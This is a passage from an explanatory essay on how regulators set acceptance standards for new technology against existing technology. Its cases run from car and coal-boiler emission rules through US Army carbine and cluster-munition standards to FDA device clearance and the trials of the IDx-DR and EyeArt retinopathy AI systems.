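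Those figures depend on how much a change in a car's value affects whether its owner scraps it. This is hard to measure because many other things affect both value and scrapping. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, by Jacobsen and van Benthem, isolates the effect of value by using changes in the petrol price. When petrol prices rise, fuel-efficient used cars gain value relative to inefficient ones, for reasons unrelated to repair costs. Using US registrations and prices, mainly from 1999 to 2009, Jacobsen and van Benthem found that a 1% rise in a used car's value reduces the rate of scrapping by about 0.7%. They then used this figure in a model of fuel-economy standards, which also apply only to new cars. Because people kept old cars longer, the standards lost 13% to 16% of their expected fuel savings, which is substantial but leaves more than four-fifths of the benefit.

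Exhaust limits have an even better record. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023) found that air pollution per mile from new American vehicles had fallen by more than 99% since the limits began in the 1960s. They attributed between half and all of the fall to the limits, based on comparisons between California's limits and federal ones, and across vehicle classes, model years and pollutants. The benefits of the limits in force during the 2000s and 2010s were 10 to 15 times the costs.

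The same work confirms that stricter limits on new cars keep old ones on the road. Vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which largely escape the limits, produce most of the pollution. The strict rule for new cars was therefore well worth having, but the exemption for older cars reduced its benefit.

### Coal boilers that outlived their exemption

Power plants last much longer than cars, so an exemption can do harm for decades. The Clean Air Act of 1970, the main US law on air pollution, set emission limits for new coal-fired boilers but exempted existing ones. Amendments in 1977 effectively required large new boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) calls the exemption the Act's tragic flaw.

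According to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), Congress expected old boilers to close after about 30 years, the normal lifespan at the time, and cleaner ones to replace them. But a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, and between 2002 and 2014 a permit for a new coal boiler took an average of 496 days. More than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

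Many of these boilers might have stayed open without the exemption. To separate its effect, the researchers compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in the boilers and in state pollution rules. They also used the variation in federal requirements by boiler size and purpose. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

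Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The published version estimates the resulting sulphur dioxide damage at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the 2022 version estimated up to $65 billion. The evidence that exempt boilers stayed in use longer and ran more is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the harm in dollars.

Other research on power plants is mixed on whether pollution rose. One study that Stavins reviews found that regulation had made plants more than 22% older between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. An existing plant could lose its exemption if its owner made major modifications, which gave owners a reason not to modernise. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that tougher enforcement of that rule was associated with lower investment at exempt plants but had no discernible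 effect on emissions.

Stavins also describes a case much closer to a pass-all-tests rule. A modern gas turbine that supplies a factory with both heat and electricity produces far less nitrogen oxide than the old boiler and distant power plant it replaces. The rules for new plants still required extra equipment to clean the turbine's exhaust. That equipment removed little pollution and cost more than $25,000 per ton removed, 25 to 75 times as much as reductions available at existing plants. A factory owner who rejected the turbine because of that cost would have kept the dirtier system.

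### The case for being strict with newcomers

Huber's critics accepted that refusing a technology can cause harm, but they thought he underestimated the danger of letting bad technology in. Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, replied mainly to a later article in which he defended "public risks". These are hazards from mass-produced or centralised technology, such as vaccines and nuclear plants, that individuals cannot easily understand or control. Huber wanted courts to leave such risks to expert agencies. Gillette and Krier concluded that he and his allies had not made a good enough case for doing so.

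They argue more generally that firms left to themselves will produce too much public risk. The harm may take decades to appear, or be spread so thinly that no victim has much reason to act. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss in 20 years. The expected loss is $1 million, but a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year values it at only about $150,000 today. The managers responsible may also have left before the loss occurs. If the damage is permanent, society can't correct it by trial and error.

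This is a good reason to make a manufacturer produce evidence before it sells anything. But it does not justify leniency towards old products, because old hazards can be just as slow and widespread. Gillette and Krier themselves cite evidence that asbestos manufacturers hid from workers what they knew about the danger.

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies are often too slow to regulate new technology. Before issuing a rule, an agency normally has to answer public comments, compare costs with benefits and prepare to defend itself in court. It seldom has enough evidence about a new technology to do this, so it waits. Meanwhile the industry hires lobbyists and employs more people, and the public gets used to the product. By the time the agency has enough evidence, the industry may be strong enough to block the rule.

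Wansley's argument rests on only three cases, fracking, e-cigarettes and driverless cars, and Wansley describes the evidence on driverless cars as only suggestive. Wansley proposes letting agencies temporarily restrict a new technology while they run experiments on it. This could even help a good technology by preventing one reckless company from causing an early accident that turns the public against the whole industry.

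Huber and Wansley are mostly describing different technologies when they seem to disagree about whether the law is too hard or too soft on new technology. Huber objects to how the law treats products that need a licence, such as drugs, food additives and nuclear plants. The products that worry Wansley could go on sale without one, so the agency had to prove harm, just as it would for an old product. In practice, how strictly the law treats a technology depends on whether it needs a licence, which only partly overlaps with whether it is new.

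Wansley's account also helps explain why wrongly accepting a product can be a worse error than wrongly rejecting one. A rejected applicant can improve its product and reapply, but an accepted product may become too entrenched to remove. Defenders of precaution add that some harms are catastrophic or irreversible. Sunstein agrees that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, even though it amounts to one expected death. He compares such caution to insurance, since most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980.

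The existing system's long record is another reason to judge a new one more strictly. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses can escape a short test, but it would appear about 1,000 times in ten million uses, so it would probably have been noticed in a system used that much. This reason holds only if someone has counted the existing system's failures and a wrong decision would do enough harm to justify the delay.

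### What survives of Huber's account

Huber's description of the two procedures is well supported if the line between them is whether a system needs a licence. Sunstein's work on loss aversion also supports Huber's explanation of why few people object, and Stavins adds the influence of firms that profit from keeping competitors out. The studies of cars and boilers confirm that strict rules for new equipment keep old equipment in use longer.

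Huber's broader claim that too much risk regulation makes life more dangerous has less support. In Gruenspecht's figures, the limits on new cars raised emissions of two pollutants by 1% or 2% for a few years and then reduced them by much more. Huber also wrote that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace, but he supported this only with examples. New cars became far cleaner than old ones largely because regulators required it. An agency that relaxed its tests because it assumed new products are safer could remove one of the reasons they are safer.

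Huber was right that agencies should be allowed to compare a new product with the one it would replace. Critics objected that some risks are too different to compare, such as a rare catastrophe and a steady run of small accidents. Huber replied that agencies with limited resources could not function if they treated every kind of risk separately. This is a practical reason to use a single measure of harm, but it does not show that the two kinds of harm are equally bad.

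Regulators can also narrow the gap by being stricter with systems already in use. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues estimated that basing annual registration fees on the pollution from each type and age of vehicle would bring benefits worth about $300 billion, mainly because owners would scrap old, dirty cars. Charging such fees only on new cars would do more harm than good. Poorer households tend to drive older cars, so the fees could fall hardest on them. In 1982, Gruenspecht considered the gentler method of paying owners $250 to scrap a 15-year-old car. He calculated that this would produce cleaner air than either the new-car limits at the time or no limits at all.

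## What happened when the US military set standards its existing weapons did not meet?

Unlike the regulators of cars, boilers and food additives, the US military writes acceptance rules for its own weapons. It already owns the weapons that new ones would replace, and its own people fight with whichever it chooses. It should therefore notice sooner than a regulator when a strict rule keeps a worse weapon in service. It has set demanding standards for rifles, cluster munitions and how explosives behave in accidents, and many of its existing weapons did not meet them.

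### The Individual Carbine competition

The M4 carbine is a shorter, lighter version of the M16 rifle, and in 2013 the US Army owned more than 483,000 of them. Critics had long complained that it jammed. When the Army tested four weapons in extreme dust in 2007, the M4 had the most failures. In 2008 the Secretary of the Army ordered an open competition for a new carbine.

*Army Requirement To Acquire Individual Carbine Not Justified* (2013), an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, describes the Army's plan for choosing a new carbine. The Army would review proposals, test the weapons for accuracy, reliability and durability, and then have soldiers try up to three remaining designs. Finally, it would compare the costs and benefits of buying the winner with those of keeping the M4A1, an improved M4.

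Eight companies reached the firing tests. Their carbines had to fire an average of 3,592 rounds between stoppages, and none of them did. In June 2013 the Army ended the competition without a winner and kept the M4A1.

The M4A1 did not meet the requirement either. In 2010 tests it averaged 1,691 rounds between jams, a figure the Army gave at a press conference only after about ten minutes of "relentless badgering", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. Each competing gun fired 25,600 rounds. Over that many, a carbine that just met the requirement would jam about 7 times and the M4A1 about 15 times.

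### Why the reliability figures differ

The gap between 3,592 and 1,691 comes from a change of ammunition. Strikehold's *US Army Improved Carbine Competition* (2013), a blog post on the Army's briefing, reports that 3,592 was the M4A1's result with an older round, the M855. The Army then switched the competition to a newer round, the M855A1, but kept the old number. The M4A1's result with the newer round was 1,691.

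The requirement therefore began as something close to a relative standard, under which a new carbine had to be at least as reliable as the M4A1. With the new ammunition, it required a carbine more than twice as reliable. Army officials said they had wanted a "leap ahead" all along, but Breaking Defense reports that the Army had not made this clear before and that industry sources had thought it wanted a modestly better M4A1. The origin of the requirement fits the industry sources' interpretation better.

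The companies also had little chance to adapt. Each received 10,800 rounds of the new ammunition for practice, few enough that it could easily have misjudged its own weapon. If stoppages happen at random, a carbine that exactly met the requirement would have more than three in that practice about 35% of the time, and one no better than the M4A1 would have three or fewer about 12% of the time.

A year later, the Washington Times (2014) obtained a confidential report by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation, which compared the M4A1 with unnamed competitors. One of them, gun C, averaged more than 2,500 rounds between stoppages that a soldier could clear, against about 500 for the M4A1. The M4A1 did best on serious stoppages, which need an armourer, averaging 6,000 rounds between them, against about 4,500 for gun C.

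| Stoppages per 10,000 rounds | M4A1 | Gun C |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier can clear | about 20 | under 4 |
| Need an armourer | about 1.7 | about 2.2 |

On these figures, gun C would have at least 16 fewer minor stoppages per 10,000 rounds and about 0.6 more serious ones. It would be the worse weapon only if one serious stoppage did more harm than about 29 minor ones. That is possible, because a soldier can clear some minor stoppages within ten seconds, while a serious one can disable the rifle for the rest of a fight.

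The M4A1's figure of 500 is hard to reconcile with the Army's 1,691. Test conditions may explain some of the difference, since the Army called its reliability test "exceptionally rigorous". Sources also disagree on whether the M4A1 took part. Strikehold reports that the Army did not include it even as a baseline, while The Washington Times reports that testers fired it during the competition without counting it as a competitor. If Strikehold is right, the 500 came from a different test and may not be comparable with gun C's result.

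With both kinds of stoppage counted, gun C would average about 1,600 rounds between stoppages and the M4A1 about 460. Gun C looks more than three times as reliable as the M4A1 in the CNA figures, but no better than the M4A1 in the Army's 2010 tests. In another chart from the CNA report, gun C was only 25% ahead.

Earlier tests show how much conditions matter. Defense Industry Daily's *The USA's M4 Carbine Controversies* describes a 2002 Marine Corps assessment in which the M4 failed 186 times in 69,000 rounds, or about once every 370 rounds. In Army tests in 2005 and 2006, new M4s and M16s averaged about 5,000 rounds between stoppages. Comparing results from tests that differ this much is of little use. The CNA figures are a good reason to think the Army may have turned away a more reliable carbine, but only a test of both weapons under the same conditions could have confirmed it.

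### The comparison that never took place

The Army had planned a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether an advantage like gun C's was worth the price of new carbines. But the analysis was to come after all the testing, and no candidate got that far. To reach it, a candidate had to double the M4A1's reliability. An unnamed US official complained to The Washington Times that "one weapon beat the pants off your incumbent", and that the Army had responded by ending the tests.

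The Army had reasons to want a large improvement over the M4. The Inspector General put the cost of buying and supporting 501,289 new carbines over 20 years at $2.52 billion. At the existing level of funding, replacing the whole stock would have taken two decades. The Army was also improving the M4 and had made 92 changes to it since 1990. *Individual Carbine competition concludes with no winner* (Lopez, 2013) reports that more than 80% of soldiers returning from combat over four years were completely satisfied with the weapon.

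These are good reasons to require a margin over the existing weapon, but they do not explain why the margin should be 112%. An organisation that wants a margin also has to measure the existing weapon with the ammunition it actually uses.

The Inspector General went further and concluded that the Army should never have held the competition and had wasted about $14 million. An Army assessment in 2008 had found gaps in what its small arms could do, but none of the solutions it proposed started with replacing the M4. Army analysis also suggested that the Army could stop buying carbines for ten years without affecting readiness.

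Part of this argument depends on the old ammunition. The Inspector General reasoned that there was no gap because the Army had based its minimum requirements on the M4A1, so the M4A1 met them. With the newer round, however, the M4A1 reached less than half of the reliability requirement.

Senator Tom Coburn, who had pressed for the competition, objected that the audit ignored the dust test. In The Washington Times (2013), his spokesman asked how anyone could calculate the cost of a weapon "that doesn't work in a firefight".

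The tests measured reliability, which affects soldiers' safety because a jam can leave a soldier unable to fire back. In an earlier CNA survey, more than half of the soldiers who carried an M4 or M16 said they had never had a stoppage during their deployment. The tests did not count casualties, and nobody can work out how many soldiers a better carbine would have protected without knowing how often a jam leads to an injury.

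### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

Test failures are linked much more directly to deaths in the case of cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells and rockets that open in mid-air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions. Some submunitions fail to explode on landing and can kill people decades later. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) cites a Red Cross estimate that 9 million to 27 million of these duds remained in Laos after the wars of the 1960s and 1970s, and that they have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

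In June 2008 the Pentagon decided that any cluster munition US forces used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded, with no waivers. Until then, using a weapon that exceeded the limit required approval from a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run US operations in a region.

Unlike the carbine requirement, the rule applied to weapons already in use. It required the military to stop using any that still failed after ten years. Only one US weapon, an air-dropped bomb called the CBU-105, met the limit. The Monitor, a group that tracks these weapons, calculates in *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020) that the military would have had to give up more than 99.9% of its stock.

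Estimates of how far the old stock exceeded the limit vary widely. Some manufacturers claim that 2% to 5% of submunitions fail, while people who clear battlefields often report 10% to 30%. Soft ground, trees, age and the method of delivery affect the rate. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a complete ban, cites tests of three common types used in US rockets and artillery shells, in which 14% to 23% failed.

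The Army passed over a design that was probably better than the old stock. In December 2008 it decided to stop buying a cluster warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5% of the submunitions were duds. That is up to 50 per 1,000, compared with 140 to 230 for the older types in testing. The new limit was fewer than 10. The comparison with the older types is rough, because the rates may not have been measured under equally difficult conditions.

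This looks like a false rejection, but it probably did little harm. US forces have hardly used cluster munitions since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. By 2020 the Monitor knew of only one later attack, in Yemen in 2009. The Army also went on to buy a better warhead for its rockets, one with no submunitions to leave behind. If it had settled for the 5% warhead in 2008, it would have had less reason to develop this alternative.

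US law allows exports of cluster munitions only if they meet the 1% limit and the buyer agrees not to use them where civilians are present. The CBU-105 had passed the 1% test, but the Monitor reports that its use in Yemen in 2015 and 2016 raised serious questions about whether these conditions were being met.

### What the Pentagon accepted instead

The Pentagon dropped the limit for existing weapons in November 2017, thirteen months before it was due to take effect. The military could keep those weapons until it had enough better ones to replace them, with no deadline. Combatant commanders could approve their use, and could also accept old cluster munitions from other countries in an emergency.

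The new policy was stricter about purchases. A new cluster munition has to meet at least one of three criteria:

- no more than 1% of its submunitions fail to explode;
- every submunition has a set of electronic safety features;
- the international treaty banning cluster munitions, which the United States has not joined, does not prohibit it.

The second option requires each submunition to run on its own power source and to have a self-destruct mechanism. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the submunition must become inoperable within 15 minutes, and one that never armed must not go off when somebody handles it. The option sets no limit on duds, so a design with 3% duds could qualify if they quickly became harmless. This is closer to what matters to a farmer who crosses the field later, provided that the safety features work as reliably in mud as on a test range.

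The third option covers weapons such as BONUS, a Swedish artillery shell with two submunitions that use sensors to find their targets. The US Army began buying it in 2018 to use until its own replacement was ready.

The Pentagon defended keeping its old cluster munitions partly by arguing in a memo that they may cause less unintended damage than using only weapons with a single warhead. Officials had argued earlier that armies without cluster munitions would fire more massed artillery and rockets, and would probably destroy more infrastructure. This argument about marginal risk could be right, but supporting it requires figures for the harm with and without cluster munitions, and the official statements that the Congressional Research Service quotes contain none.

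The Monitor's account ends in November 2020, when the 2017 policy was in force and the Army was still developing a replacement for its cluster artillery shells. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine shells from its old stock to use against Russia. The 2017 policy set no deadline for removing the old weapons, so it did not require them to be gone by 2026.

### Was the standard wrong, or the effort to meet it?

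Human Rights Watch called the reversal "a gigantic step backward". Pentagon officials told the group that the 2018 deadline had been "an aspirational goal", although the policy had allowed no exceptions. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy had introduced a bill earlier in 2017 to write the 1% limit into law. On this view, the standard was reasonable and the Pentagon failed to meet it.

The Pentagon's record supports much of this criticism. In its 2017 memo, the Pentagon conceded that several years of budgets had included too little money for replacements. According to the Monitor, research programmes to replace the submunitions in artillery shells began only in 2018, ten years after the Pentagon adopted the rule and in the last year before the deadline. The Army had started earlier on rockets and had developed a replacement warhead.

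The limit may also have been too hard to meet. The Congressional Research Service questions whether any design could stay below 1% in real conditions, where submunitions land in mud or catch in branches. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said the United States had decided it "can't produce 'safe' cluster munitions", which she saw as a reason to give them up altogether. If no design can meet the limit, it amounts to a ban, which the Pentagon had never said it wanted.

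The rule still coincided with large cuts to the stockpile. Between 2008 and 2017 the military destroyed about 3.7 million cluster munitions containing 406.7 million submunitions, and it removed a similar number from active service to await destruction. Many were surplus or obsolete, so the military might have scrapped some of them without the rule.

### Six tests for insensitive munitions

Explosives also endanger the people who store and carry them. *How Safe Should Our Weapons Be?* (Hayles 2005), a US Air War College paper, reports that four accidents on US aircraft carriers between 1966 and 1981 killed 219 sailors. The Navy later estimated that 148 of them would have survived if its weapons had been insensitive munitions, which work normally when fired but react as mildly as possible to a fire, a bullet or a nearby explosion. In May 1984 the Navy made insensitivity a design goal for all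 its munitions, and the rest of the military later followed.

A munition now has to pass six tests. *Introducing the U.S. Navy Insensitive Munitions Handbook* (Tomasello, Ward and colleagues) lists them with their passing criteria.

| Test | What the testers do | Worst reaction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cook-off | Surround it with burning fuel | Burning |
| Slow cook-off | Heat it gradually until it reacts | Burning |
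| Bullet impact | Shoot it | Burning |
| Fragment impact | Hit it with a fragment at 2,530 metres per second | Burning |
| Sympathetic reaction | Set off an identical munition beside it | Explosion |
| Shaped charge jet | Hit it with the jet from an armour-piercing charge | Explosion |

In this scheme, an explosion means that pressure bursts the casing, which is less violent than a detonation. Analysts can drop a test if the munition will never face the hazard it simulates. Otherwise, the munition must pass all six tests to be fully compliant.

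Passing one heating test does not make it easy to pass another. *Insensitive Munitions Requirements, Technology, and Testing* (Baker, 2017) explains why, using a NATO specialist's computer model of an artillery shell. In the model, when the shell is heated at 28°C an hour, the explosive ignites near its surface and the gas escapes through vents. At 3.3°C an hour, the explosive ignites in the middle and the gas cannot escape.

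A pass-or-fail result can also hide an improvement. Baker describes tests of a 4 mm protective liner around five explosives. Without the liner, a fast fragment made four of them detonate and the fifth partly detonate. With it, three deflagrated, meaning they burned fast enough to throw pieces, and two exploded. All five reactions were milder with the liner, but none was mild enough to pass.

### "To the extent practicable"

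Congress turned the policy into law in 2001. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring safety regarding insensitive munitions* requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure "to the extent practicable" that insensitive munitions are safe when something unplanned happens to them. The law does not define the phrase, but in ordinary use it limits the duty to what is feasible, so the Secretary can buy a weapon that fails a test if no workable design would pass. Under the Pentagon's directive, which sounds stricter, all systems containing explosives "shall comply" with the criteria.

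The military can still buy weapons that do not meet the standards if it gets a waiver. A 2004 rule that Baker quotes requires each waiver request to include a plan, with milestones, for bringing later purchases of the same weapon closer to full compliance and eventually achieving it. A council of senior officers decides whether to grant the waiver. Under the later system that Tomasello and colleagues describe, each programme office submits its plans every two years, and the council's approval also serves as permission to buy the non-compliant munitions in those plans until the next round. Any other non-compliant munition needs a separate waiver.

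Some other countries grade munitions instead. Baker describes national systems that award one, two or three stars, or that set requirements according to the hazards each munition is likely to face. A buyer can then see that a two-star munition is safer than a one-star munition, even though neither passes every test.

### Did waivers solve the problem?

Waivers solved the part of the problem that arose in the carbine competition. A munition that fails one test can still enter service, so the rule need not leave troops with an older and more dangerous one. But a waiver request must explain how the new munition will be improved, and need not show that it is already safer than the one it replaces. The council could therefore approve a munition that is worse than its predecessor if the request included a plan to improve it.

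It is harder to tell whether the plans lead to safer weapons. Between 1985 and 2000 the recorded progress was mostly in rules and test methods. The US military began coordinating these tests with its storage and transport tests in 1994, and NATO countries ratified a common standard in 1998. The weapons improved more slowly. In 2005, 21 years after the Navy's order, Hayles found that only one major Air Force weapon, a long-range missile called JASSM, was fully compliant.

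That figure has less to do with waivers than with how little the Air Force had pursued the insensitive munitions requirements. It had concentrated on a different safety measure, which determines how far apart it must store its explosives, and had generally adopted the requirements only in joint programmes with the Navy, such as JASSM.

Accident records can't settle the question either, because large accidents are rare. Hayles counts only one major US munitions accident between the late 1980s and 2005, a fire at Camp Doha in Kuwait in 1991 that killed 3 people and destroyed more than 150 vehicles. Baker describes a more hopeful case from 2009, in which a bomb set fire to an armoured vehicle carrying seven soldiers and sixteen mortar rounds of an insensitive design. All seven soldiers survived, and one credited the design of the rounds with preventing a much worse disaster.

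Waivers may have helped the standard last. The Pentagon abandoned its 1% limit on cluster munitions before exceptions to it were due to end. The law on insensitive munitions, which only ever required what was practicable, was still in force in February 2026.

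## How does medical device approval weigh a new device against an existing one?

Under the most common route to the US market, the FDA clears a new medical device if it is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The council that grants waivers for munitions does not have to make such a comparison between new and old weapons. The FDA's relative standard avoids the main fault of a pass-all-tests rule, but it depends heavily on which older device the manufacturer chooses for the comparison.

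### Three routes to the market

Congress created the system in 1976. The law put devices into three classes: class I for low risk, class II for moderate risk and class III for high risk, which includes many implants (RAPS, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers*, 2013).

The most common route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, or one that itself came through 510(k). The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) sets out the steps of a review:

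1. The reviewers confirm that the predicate is legally on the market.
2. They check that both devices have the same intended use. If not, they refuse clearance.
3. If the technology is also the same, they clear the new device.
4. If the technology differs, they ask whether it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, they refuse clearance.
5. Otherwise, they look at test data to decide whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

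These submissions seldom include data from patients. Manufacturers rely mostly on bench tests of properties such as strength and wear, and sometimes on animal studies or computer simulations.

De Novo classification is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its probable risks. If it grants the request, it writes "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of the same type. Those later devices can use the 510(k) route, with the first device as their predicate.

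Premarket approval, the strictest route, is meant for class III devices. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, normally with clinical data. The cardiologist Rita Redberg points out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even this route does not guarantee a randomised trial.

Therefore, only a device that resembles an older one can be cleared by comparison. A device based on a new principle may fail at the fourth step even if it is much safer than the treatment doctors now use. Its maker then has to take one of the other routes. Huber's complaint about old and new food additives partly applies here, since devices already on sale in 1976 could serve as predicates even though nobody had assessed them.

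### Trading more risk for more benefit

A new device seldom matches its predicate in every respect. The 2018 guidance covers devices that reach the fifth step with a different balance of benefits and risks from their predicates. Under it, reviewers consider the benefits together and the risks together, so a device does not have to match its predicate on every individual benefit and risk.

| | Risk equal or lower | Risk higher |
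|---|---|---|
| Benefit equal or higher | Generally cleared | Weigh benefits against risks |
| Benefit lower | Weigh benefits against risks | Generally refused |

One hypothetical example in the guidance is a powered rongeur, a tool for cutting away bone during spinal surgery. The new model cuts deeper than its predicate, which puts nerve roots, blood vessels and the membrane around the spinal cord at greater risk. But it shortens the operation, so patients spend less time under anaesthetic and have less exposure to infection. Its shape also helps surgeons reach awkward places without damaging nearby tissue.

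Bench tests did not address the added risk, so the manufacturer supplied an animal study comparing the two tools directly. In the study, injuries were rare and operations were shorter, but using too large a size caused more injuries. The manufacturer added instructions for choosing the size from measurements taken before surgery. The FDA concludes that it would probably clear this tool, because the small increase in risk comes with a real increase in benefit.

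A device with less risk and less benefit than its predicate can also pass in principle. The guidance gives the example of a laser for toenail fungus that uses much less power than its predicate and is safer. In a clinical study, however, the laser did not work for most patients, and the manufacturer's photographs and data were inconsistent. The FDA would probably refuse it because its benefit was both considerably smaller and uncertain.

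A requirement to match the predicate on every measure would have rejected the rongeur. The guidance avoids that mistake by letting reviewers judge the trade-off. It doesn't specify how to weigh a nerve injury against an hour of anaesthetic, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree. It also states that the FDA will generally refuse a device with more risk or less benefit, so the manufacturer has to argue for an exception. The FDA still listed the guidance as final in June 2026.

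### What the IDx-DR trial had to prove

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a medical diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness but is treatable if found early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR analyses photographs taken at a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. It had no predicate, so it took the De Novo route.

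*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to provide the correct answers. IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was one of its directors and shareholders.

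The trial's main measures were sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease and 621 did not.

| | Value to rule out | Stated target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
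| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its "superiority endpoints" of 85% and 82.5%. Under the statistical plan, the trial had to reject the null hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%. The 85% figure was the alternative hypothesis, the sensitivity the planners assumed when calculating how many patients they needed. The trial could therefore meet its sensitivity requirement even though the interval reached down to 81.8%.

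The trial therefore showed, at a 2.5% significance level, that sensitivity was above 75%. Its best estimate was above 85%, but it did not establish that the true sensitivity was that high. To show that sensitivity was above 75%, IDx-DR had to detect disease in about 161 of the 198 patients who had it, and it did so in 173. Showing that sensitivity was above 85% would have required about 179 detections, which a system with a true sensitivity of 87% would achieve only about 9% of the time.

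The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), calls 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity "performance thresholds". If the trial's estimates also had to reach those figures, the rule was stricter than the hypothesis tests alone, and a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would have failed it about half the time.

The trial counted as a success only if it rejected both null hypotheses, so its success criterion was a pass-all-tests rule with two tests. A system that exactly matched the planners' assumptions had about an 81% chance of passing both. The trial also had a target that was not part of the formal definition of success, which was for newly trained staff to get four good photographs from at least 80% of patients. The system accepted the images of 96% of patients.

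Missing results make the difference between 75% and 85% more important. Forty patients had no grade from the reading centre. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval is still above 75%, but the estimate is below 85%.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. The trial was harder because novices took the photographs and the reading centre saw more than twice as much of the retina as the system did. IDx-DR would have failed an acceptance limit based on the laboratory result, such as 95%.

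### Are ophthalmologists really so much worse?

In its summary, the FDA explains why early detection is valuable and why a missed case is tolerable, mainly because the disease develops slowly and patients are screened again. The summary does not compare IDx-DR with doctors, but Abràmoff and colleagues note that ophthalmologists in earlier studies had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73%, which would have failed the test that IDx-DR passed.

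The 33% comes from a 1993 study by Pugh and colleagues, in which ophthalmologists performed dilated-pupil exams on 352 patients, some recruited as early as 1988. The 34% comes from *The sensitivity and specificity of single-field nonmydriatic monochromatic digital fundus photography* (Lin, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2002), which covered 197 patients. The 73% comes from Lawrence's 2004 study of two digital-video systems for photographing the retina.

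These figures cannot be compared fairly with IDx-DR's 87%. The doctors examined different patients, and in the first two studies they did so 14 to 30 years earlier. The correct answers came from photographs, which suits a system that reads photographs. Lin and colleagues also found that the doctors mainly missed early disease. Most importantly, the comparison leaves out specificity, which was 99% for the ophthalmologists in Pugh's study and 100% in Lin's, against about 90% for IDx-DR. The doctors missed many more cases but hardly ever referred a patient unnecessarily.

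Other estimates of doctors' accuracy are higher. *Global Prevalence of Diabetic Retinopathy in Pediatric Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of studies in young people, cites a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 95% for one standard way of examining the eye. It also says that doctors' examinations are better than photographs for detecting retinal swelling and the early growth of new blood vessels.

Lim, Regillo and colleagues (2022) made a much fairer comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Ophthalmologists and a rival AI system, EyeArt, assessed the same 521 patients, and the Wisconsin reading centre again supplied the correct answers. The doctors had a sensitivity of 27.7% and a specificity of 99.6%, compared with 96.4% and 88.4% for EyeArt. Retina specialists detected a larger share of diseased eyes (22 of 37) than general ophthalmologists did (35 of 170).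 Some of the paper's authors worked for EyeArt's maker.

About a fifth of the eyes in that study had more than mild disease. Applied to 1,000 such eyes, 200 of them diseased, the rates give these results:

| Per 1,000 eyes | Ophthalmologists | EyeArt |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes missed | 145 | 7 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 3 | 93 |

EyeArt would find about 137 more diseased eyes but make 90 more unnecessary referrals. If only 50 eyes in 1,000 were diseased, it would find about 34 more and make 106 extra referrals, or roughly three for each additional case. That is probably still a good exchange, because an unnecessary referral takes up a specialist's time, while a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. Many of the missed cases were probably early ones, though, and a later examination might catch them.

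There is good evidence that these AI systems detect more disease than ophthalmologists, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. A relative standard can also become a pass-all-tests rule. A regulator that required an AI system to match ophthalmologists on both sensitivity and specificity would have rejected EyeArt for its lower specificity and left patients with an examination that missed most of the disease.

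### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

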